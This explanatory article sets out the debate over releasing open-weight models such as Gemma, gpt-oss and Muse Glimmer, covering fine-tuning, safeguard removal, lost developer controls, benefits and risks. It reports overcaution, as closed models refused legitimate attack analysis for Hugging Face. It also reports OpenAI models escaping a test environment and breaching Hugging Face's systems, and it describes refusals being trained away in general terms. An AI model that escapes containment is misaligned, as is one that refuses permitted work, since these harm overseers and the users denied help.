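# Releasing small open-weight models built from frontier research: the debate over Gemma and models like it

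## What Gemma-style models are and what releasing their weights means

Gemma is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind. Since February 2024, the laboratory has published each Gemma model as files that anyone may download, keep and alter. Google keeps the files for its strongest models, called Gemini, on its own servers, and people use those models through an app or a paid programming interface. The two families share research, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma*, describes the family as lightweight open models built from the technology behind Gemini.

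Other laboratories have since divided their models in a similar way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but not its best ones, and Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The debate is over whether a laboratory with frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, should release a smaller related model that it cannot take back.

### Weights, and who holds them

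A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion of them. To write a reply, a program breaks the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program is ordinary software and free to download. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

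An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Companies and reporters often call open-weight models "open source", but that term implies more than most of these releases include, because a developer can publish weights and still keep the training data and training code private. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), for instance, describes the pre-training data in about a sentence, as a broad collection of web documents, code, images and audio that runs to January 2025.

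That gap matters to someone who wants to check what a model learned from, but much less to someone who only wants to use or change the model, because the developer has already done the expensive training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on a single chip. Altering finished weights takes far less computing. Google tells developers in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that they can adapt the model on a gaming graphics card.

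### Pre-trained models, instruction-tuned models and fine-tuning

Developers make a model like Gemma in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large body of text through the model and, at every token, adjust the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model is good at continuing text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style, since the web is full of lists of questions. In the second stage, instruction tuning, they train the model further on requests and good replies until it behaves like an assistant.

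Google publishes both the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 4, which differ in their safety training. A chatbot declines to give instructions for a weapon because its developer trained it to, mostly during fine-tuning. The policies in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, and Google describes them as standards for its fine-tuned models. Google filtered the training data for the pre-trained version but had not yet begun refusal training, so someone who starts from that version has few trained refusals to remove.

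Fine-tuning continues the same training process on a finished model, using data chosen for a particular purpose. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, fine-tuned Gemma into a Bulgarian-first model called BgGPT. The weights shift towards the examples in the same way whether the data is Bulgarian prose or harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The second use is called safeguard removal, which means changing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

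### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Developers can put safeguards, meaning measures against harmful use, in two places. The first is inside the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they can filter its training data so that the model is less likely to contain hazardous information. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from its earlier GPT-4o model to remove hazardous material, particularly biosecurity knowledge, from the pre-training data.

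The second place for safeguards is the service through which people reach the model. The developer of a closed model can run a separate program that checks each request and reply, keep logs, have staff review them for patterns of abuse, and shut the accounts of people who break the rules. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so people who download the weights don't get them. A developer can offer substitutes, such as Google's ShieldGemma 2, a model that checks another model's input and output against set policies. A company that builds a product on Gemma can install it, but a person who wants unfiltered answers can leave it out.

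OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" because other people would build systems with the model and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. For a product, it would publish a "system card", which covers the model together with the protections around it.

Google tested the safety of Gemma 4 without filters, which is the right condition because people will download the model without any. It reports minimal policy violations at every model size. Those results cover only the model as Google trained it. OpenAI argues in its own model card that tests of an open-weight model should also include versions fine-tuned by a malicious party, because releasing the weights makes those versions possible too.

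### What happens at a release

For example, Meta put the weights of Muse Glimmer on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's announcement, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists support from the first day in several of the standard programs for running models, so developers didn't have to wait for someone to work out how to use the files.

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, has since posted a copy of the model under its own name, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, and a compressed edition, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. A user of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, can download and start the compressed edition with one typed command, without any involvement from Meta.

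Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, typically about 4 instead of 16, so people with less computer memory can run the model. Muse Glimmer needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory before compression and under 20 after it, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports a small accuracy loss: 0.2 per cent for a version that requires 32 gigabytes of graphics memory and 1 per cent for one that fits in 24. Outsiders can compress the models themselves, but Meta and Google also publish compressed versions.

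People fine-tune a released model and republish the result, which others then fine-tune again. Google does this with its own models. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. MedGemma 2, for healthcare developers, also builds on Gemma 4, and its makers expect hospitals and software firms to adapt it further. The person who eventually uses such a model may be three or four steps removed from the version Google tested, and may have no Google account or reason to contact the company.

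### Which controls end and which remain

OpenAI says in its model card that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access. A developer loses four controls in particular when it publishes a model's weights.

- Monitoring. A closed developer can see what people ask its model. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* Google does commit itself to "monitoring downstream model usage", and it can watch public variants, published projects and traffic on its own cloud. A request typed on a laptop with no internet connection leaves it nothing to watch.
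- Account bans. Running a downloaded file requires no account. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can ban one of them, who can then go to another host or run the model at home.
- Forced updates. If somebody finds a trick that defeats a closed model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model and swap it for every user at once. With open weights the repair is a new file, and the people who liked the flaw will keep the old one.
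- Recall. The developer can delete its page and ask Hugging Face to delete the copies it hosts. The files on private disks stay where they are.

The developer makes every decision before publication, including what data to train on, what to filter out, how strongly to train refusals, how large a model to release, and whether to publish the pre-trained version at all. Meta added safety training to a much larger model it released in October 2026 because people can modify open weights and run them independently, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Such training may not survive modification.

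The developer also keeps some legal control through the licence. Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer are all released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification, and OpenAI adds a usage policy to gpt-oss. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks its terms, if the developer learns who they are, but it doesn't change what the model can do.

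Finally, the developer decides whether to release the next model. Google writes that it will share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Because a release cannot be reversed, the developer has to make most of its judgements beforehand, when nobody outside has had months to experiment with the weights.

### The model families

Google followed the first Gemma with Gemma 2 later in 2024, Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n (a version for small devices) in 2025, and Gemma 4 in April 2026. Google says it built Gemma 4 from the research and technology behind Gemini 3. It released Gemma 4 in four sizes in April and added a fifth, with 12 billion parameters, on 3 June. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes the fifth as a model for laptops.

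OpenAI's two gpt-oss models accept only text. OpenAI trained them to reason using techniques similar to those behind o3, which was one of its leading closed models at the time. It reports that the larger gpt-oss model performs nearly as well as o4-mini, a smaller closed model from the same generation as o3.

Meta's case has the most direct link between an open model and a closed one. Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026, a break with its older open Llama models, as reported in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Four months later it released the open model Muse Glimmer, which it had trained largely by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the output probabilities of the larger Muse Spark.

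The table lists the models' sizes and the memory their weights occupy. The Gemma figures come from the technical report and cover text use only. The gpt-oss figures come from OpenAI's model card, and the Muse Glimmer figures come from Business Today.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory for weights, full / compressed | Hardware | Closed sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | April 2026 | 2.3B effective, 5B in all | 4.6 / 0.8 GB | Phone, Raspberry Pi | Gemini 3 |
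| Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 4.5B effective, 8B in all | 9.0 / 2.3 GB | Phone, Raspberry Pi | Gemini 3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 12B | 24.0 / 7.65 GB | Laptop | Gemini 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | April 2026 | 26B, 3.8B active | 52.0 / 16.2 GB | Consumer graphics card (compressed) | Gemini 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31B | 64.0 / 19.2 GB | Consumer graphics card (compressed) | Gemini 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 20.9B, 3.6B active | Published compressed, 12.8 GiB | Computer with 16 GB of memory | o3, o4-mini |
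| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 116.8B, 5.1B active | Published compressed, 60.8 GiB | One 80 GB data-centre chip | o3, o4-mini |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30B | Over 55 / under 20 GB | Graphics card with 24 to 32 GB (compressed) | Muse Spark |

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. The term applies to mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks and send each token through only a few of them. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer divided this way has 128 blocks and uses four per token. The computer has to store all the weights but multiplies by only a small part of them for each token, so the model answers faster than its full size would suggest. The "effective" parameter counts of the two smallest Gemmas leave out large tables, because the program looks up values in them instead of multiplying by them.

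Gemma and gpt-oss are small compared with the biggest open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. The Gemma report lists Kimi K2.6 at one trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. The larger gpt-oss model, though, has almost four times as many parameters as the largest Gemma and needs a chip that few people own, but a business can rent one.

On 15 October 2026, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it was releasing the weights of a version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and runs on a pair of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Muse Glimmer's larger sibling is therefore no longer wholly closed, and any estimate of the risk Muse Glimmer adds has to count the larger model as already available. Google has not released Gemini's weights. Its December 2026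 releases, CellGemma and MedGemma 2, are specialised models built on Gemma 4 and do not start a new generation.

### How widely people use them

When Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026, it said that Gemma models had been downloaded more than 400 million times and that developers had published more than 100,000 variants, or modified versions. On 20 August, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion. If Google counted the same way both times, Gemma was downloaded more times in those few months than in the previous two years. The figure for variants was again "over one-hundred thousand".

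These are Google's own numbers, and they are hard to interpret. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out that the company published no method and no breakdown by model, year or platform, and did not say how many of the variants anyone still uses. The count also excludes the copies of Gemma built into Android and Chrome, according to a Google engineer.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. One engineer's servers may fetch the same files every time they restart, and one download on a hospital's server may serve a thousand staff. Google's MedGemma family of medical models has had over 10 million downloads and just over 60,000 unique users, according to Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026), or about 170 downloads per user. At that ratio, a billion downloads would mean some six million users, but there is no particular reason to think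 that the ratio for a specialist medical tool holds for the whole Gemma family.

Counts of variants also depend on who is counting. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, while Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site. Some of the difference is presumably due to derivatives hosted elsewhere, but the gap is still a reason to treat Google's figure of 100,000 Gemma variants as rough. No count of either kind records what people do with the model or how many of them have removed its refusals. The totals do show that Gemma has spread far too widely for anyone to recall it.

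### The three positions and what divides them

Supporters of release argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made this case, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Opponents argue that a laboratory should not publish a product of frontier research when it cannot recall the weights and others can train away the safeguards. A third group would allow release on conditions, such as testing how much harm a modified version could do, giving access in stages, or keeping the weights private above a set level of capability.

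Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. One is how much of a closed model's ability its small open relative ends up with, and how soon. If it ends up with very little, opponents of release lose much of their case. If a model on a home computer can do today what frontier models did a year ago, a decision about releasing it concerns dangers that frontier models have already shown. Another is tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard withstands deliberate changes to the weights, and whether developers can increase it by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

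In discussions of harm, researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what other models, search engines and books already make possible. A small model might give a would-be attacker real uplift but add little marginal risk if a stronger open-weight model was already available. People disagree about how much weight to give that argument, since every laboratory can point to the others' models. There is now more than two years of experience with what people have done with these models, good and bad.

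## The case for releasing the weights

Google first released Gemma on 21 February 2024 and explained why the same day in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era*. It wrote that an open release guarantees people access to the technology and lets them adapt it to their own purposes. It also wrote that the lack of restrictions raises the risk from malicious users, and that it had therefore held Gemma to a higher bar than its closed models when testing for abuse and harm.

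When Gemma 4 came out two years later, Google said developers need autonomy, control and clarity. They may modify the model as they like and run it privately on their own machines, and they know their rights because the new licence is a standard one. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms of use, in which developers agreed to avoid harmful uses.

### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and IBM, published an open letter to American policymakers on 24 July 2026 in defence of open weights. Google and OpenAI were not on the first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but both signed within days. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) counts 50 signatories by 27 July and quotes Pichai, who runs Google, as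 "very happy to support this". By 3 August there were more than 270, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists both Google and OpenAI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did not sign.

The Trump administration was debating at the time how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits. The signatories ask the government to fund computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

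The signatories don't promise to publish anything, so Google's signature is little evidence of its plans for Gemini. They also don't distinguish between a model for a laptop and one with a trillion parameters. In the passage most relevant to Gemma, which is about cost, they say organisations should keep the largest models for the hardest problems and run small, specialised ones for everything else.

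Anthropic's absence is weaker evidence that it opposes small open models than it seems. The company has said that it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### Research on a model's internals

Researchers studying how a model arrives at an answer need to see the numbers it computes along the way, but a paid interface normally returns only the answer. Supporters of release conclude that independent research on a model's internals needs published weights, and Gemma has provided a good deal of evidence for this view.

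While Gemma processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *x*. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the same one may be high for several unrelated subjects. One hypothesis is that the model has to represent more features (a language, say, or a tone of voice) than the list has room for, so it spreads each feature over many numbers. Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives its first step as

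$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

where *M* and *b* are learned, *c* is a far longer list than *x*, and ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. The second step rebuilds *x* from *c*. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises non-zero entries, so only a few entries of *c* are active at a time, and each tends to stand for something a person can recognise. Researchers can then look up which texts activate an entry, or turn it up and watch how the model's replies change.

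Training one autoencoder is manageable, but a full study needs one for every part of the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, wrote that the cost of training so many had limited such research outside industry, and they published a ready-made set covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. VentureBeat reports that the set contains more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family (Google DeepMind, 2025). *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* then used it to study what fine-tuning does inside a model.

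Restricted access could give some researchers much of the same benefit as a public release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access in place of a choice between open and closed, and Google itself wrote in 2024 that it would keep exploring staged releases and access through an interface. A laboratory could lend its weights to approved universities under contract, or let them run experiments on its servers. Established research groups would lose little under these arrangements, but students without the right affiliation would lose a lot, as would anyone who wanted to check those groups' results. The laboratory would also choose who gets to examine its product.

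Vetted access is therefore a partial substitute. But the research argument also justifies less than its supporters usually claim, because researchers need some capable open model, not every new one. The fine-tuning study appeared in May 2026, a month after Gemma 4, but it drew on tools made for Gemma 3, so it would have lost nothing if Google had kept Gemma 4 private. Researchers who study newer behaviour, such as how models use tools over many steps, have a stronger case for access to newer weights.

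### Data that stays with the user

Users who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, so they keep their data, can work offline, and don't have to worry that the developer will alter or retire the model. The law may forbid a hospital to send patient records to the developer of a closed model, and a rural clinic may have no reliable connection. Satellites have little bandwidth to spare, and Farabet and Lacombe report that NASA and two companies run Gemma in orbit, partly to analyse images on board.

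All this matters only if a model small enough to run locally is also good enough to use. One example is MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter version, small enough for a laptop, with an Alibaba model of the same size and with Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro. These are some of the scores, out of 100.

| Task | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
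|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| Harder, expert-level questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 16.4 | 17.5 | 78.2 |
| Questions about a patient's health record (EHRQA) | 89.6 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (MIMIC CXR, first test set) | 89.5 | 78.5 | 85.0 |
| Eye photographs (EyePACS) | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Skin conditions (DermMCQA) | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
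| MRI scans, classification | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |

The small model is far behind Gemini in medical knowledge and reasoning, and also trails the general-purpose Alibaba model, but it beats both on several kinds of image. This is roughly what one would expect from specialised training, because a small model has less room for general knowledge but can learn a narrow visual task well from several hundred thousand labelled scans.

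The image results probably overstate MedGemma's ability somewhat. Google ran the tests, tuned the prompts for its own model by hand, and drew the MRI test scans from the same dataset as 167,674 of the training examples, though it kept the test cases separate. It also warns against deploying the model without further clinical fine-tuning. Farabet and Lacombe say that the All India Institute of Medical Sciences uses MedGemma to support outpatient triage and that others use it in systems for health workers in rural Uganda, but they report no results for patients.

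A hospital can keep its records confidential without public weights. It can sign a contract that requires a cloud company to keep them private, or a developer could install a closed model on the hospital's own machines. Large hospitals in rich countries can negotiate such terms, but a clinic in rural Uganda would probably have no model without a free download. The argument for release is therefore stronger for people with less money and worse connections.

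### Languages and fields that large companies neglect

Companies build their models mainly for the customers who bring in the most money. Adapting published weights is cheap, so a university or a ministry can build a version that no large company would consider worthwhile.

INSAIT's BgGPT, the Bulgarian model, is one of Google's standard examples. Google also mentions Project Navarasa, which covers India's 22 official languages, and a system in Ukraine that automates state licensing. The company calls BgGPT "pioneering" but gives no scores comparing it with ordinary Gemma or with Gemini, so it is unclear from Google's account how much better its Bulgarian is than a large closed model's. BgGPT is still evidence that an institute in a country of fewer than seven million people thought the work worth doing.

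The gap may shrink. Google trained Gemma 4 on more than 140 languages, and the better general models become at small languages, the less a national version can add in quality. INSAIT could still keep running and improving BgGPT if Google lost interest in Bulgarian, an option that a Gemini subscriber doesn't have.

The best-documented scientific example is Cell2Sentence-Scale, which researchers from Yale and Google built by training the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on data from single cells. The method turns a cell into text by listing its genes in order of activity, so a language model can learn from cells much as it learns from sentences.

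The team wanted to make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells check these fragments. Many tumours display too few. Interferon, which the immune system produces as a signal, makes cells display more. The team used the model to predict the effects of drugs with and without interferon. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that the model predicted one drug, silmitasertib, would increase antigen presentation only when interferon was present.

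The team then tested this on human neuroendocrine cells, a type not in the training data. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, a low dose of interferon alone increased it modestly, and the two together increased it markedly. Digital Health Insights (2025) puts the increase at 50 per cent and notes that the researchers published the work as a preprint.

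The laboratory confirmed a specific prediction in cultured cells, including that the drug does nothing on its own. A treatment would still have to work in animals and then in patients, and most candidates fail at one of those stages. Farabet and Lacombe later wrote that the model "discovered a novel cancer therapy pathway", leaving out the word "potential" from Google's original headline.

This discovery may not have needed public weights, since Google's own researchers were on the team and could have worked with an unpublished model. Openness is useful afterwards, because the team put the finished model online with vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*. A laboratory with no connection to Google can now run its own drug screens or check whether the silmitasertib prediction was luck.

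### Tools for defenders

The signatories' security argument is that restricting open weights would hurt defenders. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models that they can run on their own systems to find and fix weaknesses first. Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter and described open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported.

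An incident that same month gave them an example, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with two of Anthropic's closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards misclassified the analysis of an attack as an attack. Hugging Face did the analysis with open models on its own machines. A developer of closed models could reduce the problem by giving known security teams a version with looser filters, but the teams would need that access before a break-in.

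A company can examine an attack by itself, but preventing one is harder because it depends on how quickly other people act. Suppose a new open model can find a flaw in a widely used program. The program's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, then write, test and publish a fix, and every hospital and town council that runs the program has to install it. An attacker with the same model needs to find only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. If defenders patch slowly, releasing the model to everyone at once may help attackers before it helps defenders.

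Defenders have one lasting advantage in that they can search their own code before releasing it. Whether that outweighs the delay is an empirical question, and the signatories offer no figures on it. Astral Codex Ten says a win for the defenders would be shocking, but that finding out would take few enough resources to be worth a try.

Supporters often compare open models with open-source software. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation concedes that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, but says that people can also fix what they can see. That works well for source code, where a stranger can find a faulty line and submit a correction, but a model's weights contain no such lines. Tools like Gemma Scope are an early attempt to make weights readable.

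A security team running a 31-billion-parameter model doesn't have tools "comparable" to those of an attacker with a frontier model. The Hugging Face episode therefore supports the case for strong open models more clearly than the case for small ones like Gemma.

### Power over AI, and who gains from spreading it

People increasingly depend on AI for their work. If a few companies control the models, they can raise prices, decide which questions people may ask, or cut off a customer. A government can also pressure a handful of firms much more easily than thousands of independent users, which is part of the concern in the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so wide release limits this power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's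 *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Some evidence suggests that open weights hold prices down. Cybernews reports that the European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says that its coding costs fell by 90 per cent. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), cites his organisation's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the money. He takes those figures as a sign of what the closed laboratories stand to lose.

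Releasing a small model distributes less power than this suggests. Google decides whether there will be a Gemma 5 and how good it will be, and few of the people who hold Gemma's weights could afford to train a successor themselves. Google also keeps its strongest model and most of the influence that comes with it. Krikorian himself thinks, as his essay explains, that power is moving from the models to the software around them, which controls what an AI system can access, remember and do. If so, a company can give away weights and still lock its customers in.

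Financial interest may explain why companies signed the letter. Axios observes that a company's business is a good predictor of its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed later, rent out the computers that run other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and cheap substitutes threaten their margins. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

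Commercial motives explain quite well who signed first. They explain OpenAI's signature less well, though OpenAI gave up nothing by signing and already has open models. They fit Google's conduct rather closely: it gives away models that attract developers, points those developers to Google Cloud when they need more computing, and does not release the model it charges for. But a motive is not evidence about whether an argument is sound. Hugging Face did need open models in July, whatever Nvidia earns from them. The motives are a reason to check what the signatories left out. Mainly, they did not say how capable a model would have to be before they would want it kept closed.

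### Availability elsewhere

Supporters also argue that withholding a model achieves little when others publish similar ones. This argument does not depend on the benefits of release being large. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight releases from eight developers, five of them Chinese, between February 2023 and August 2026. Krikorian points out that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries about were never customers. Those people can already choose among some two million open models on Hugging Face.

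Supporters of release argue that a person who wants to do harm will use whichever suitable model is available. If Google withholds Gemma, that person will use another model and do the same harm, while a law-abiding company that wanted Gemma has to do without. On this argument, releasing Gemma has a low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the harm people could already do with other models.

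If the alternatives are good enough for attackers, they should be good enough for law-abiding companies too, and releasing the weights would add little for either. Supporters therefore have to show that lawful users care about things attackers don't, which they plausibly do. A hospital or a government office may have rules against Chinese software, and it will want a clear licence, a supplier it can name and a model that behaves decently without extra work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, as close to the best closed models in ability but far behind them on safety, a gap that an attacker would count as an advantage.

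The premise that the alternatives are comparable also needs checking for each release. For MedGemma 1.5 it holds in part, since the Alibaba model of the same size answers medical exam questions better but reads scans much worse. For Gemma 4, Google itself claimed otherwise. It marketed the models as the most capable open family "byte for byte", with the largest version ranking third among all open models on a popular leaderboard and ahead of rivals 20 times its size. If that is right, people with only a laptop, including attackers, gained abilities in April 2026 that no existing download could have given them.

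## The case against releasing the weights

Hardly anyone in this debate asks for a ban on open-weight models. A month after the open letter, Astral Codex Ten found that nobody had claimed to lead the opposing side and that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral. The people who are worried share an argument about where continuing to release ever better models will lead. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

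### Anthropic's position

In July 2023, before Gemma existed, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the growth of open-source models was "going down a very dangerous path" and that a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*. He was especially concerned about biology. In testimony recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. He thought AI models were likely to bring biological risks within two to three years.

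That period ended in July 2026, the month of the open letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the "most prominent holdout". In a statement the company published on 27 July, Amodei denied that it had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, and he thinks publishing weights has no bearing on that danger. His second fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to guard them or monitor their use and nobody can withdraw them. He would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open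 or closed, and exempt weaker ones. He sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

By Amodei's standard, Google should keep publishing small models like Gemma as long as tests show that they lack dangerous capabilities.

Two days before the open letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies, which stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, were warning Washington about powerful open weights. OpenAI signed the letter anyway. Amodei admits a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal.

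### Why a mistake would be permanent

The argument against routine release runs as follows.

1. A developer cannot undo a release.
2. Nobody can watch how people use the model on their own machines.
3. Whoever has the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained into them.
4. Models of any given size become more capable every year.
5. A developer that releases models as a matter of routine will therefore publish a dangerous one at some point, and will have no way to correct the error.

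The signatories of the open letter largely concede the first two steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the benefits of open models seriously, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

*The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer from The Counterfactual, points out that refusal training teaches a model to decline to use certain knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything about weapons.

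The claim that a dangerous release is bound to come is less secure. Suppose each release has a probability *p* of being dangerous in a way that the developer's tests miss. If the releases are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in *n* releases is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each release has a probability *p* of 2 per cent of being a mistake, 20 releases have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the true value of *p*. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because at 2 per cent a developer would get through all 20 releases safely about two times in three. If models keep improving and tests do not, *p* will rise.

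A laboratory that keeps its model closed can make the same mistakes as one that releases the weights, but it can correct those mistakes. An open model can keep causing harm for as long as an attacker finds the old weights useful, which depends largely on how fast defences improve.

A delay before open release may help defenders much more against hacking than against biological weapons. AISI treats the time between a closed model and an open one of similar ability as preparation time for defenders, and in July 2026 it put that gap at four to seven months for hacking. If software makers use the time to fix the flaws that such models can find, the open model will do less damage than if it had appeared alongside the closed one. Amodei doubts that defenders would have the same chance in biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon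 quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take several years even in the best case. If so, the irreversibility argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, and a single policy for "dangerous capabilities" would overlook that difference.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. The Counterfactual points out that people can fine-tune it on virology protocols or the literature on DNA synthesis. They can also connect it to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. When deciding whether to release a model, the developer therefore has to allow for changes that other people may make years later.

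Permanence also weakens regulation. At the 2023 hearing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed letting the government order the recall of an AI system that broke certain rules, until its maker could show that this would never happen again. He expected the threat of going out of business to push companies to understand their own systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A government could still fine a company that published dangerous weights or stop it from selling related products, but a recall order would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

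### Monitoring as a deterrent

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security writer Joshua Saxe argues that monitoring affects attackers even before it catches them. He writes that before June 2026, attackers who wanted a frontier model had to use a company's service. They could open fake accounts and talk the model into helping, but the company kept logs. If it later discovered them, defenders could read their methods, goals and lists of targets.

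Even an attacker who gets past every filter risks exposure. If he loses an account he can open another, but he can't erase a log that names the companies he planned to rob next. Saxe thinks the fear of exposure helped limit attackers' use of AI agents in the preceding months.

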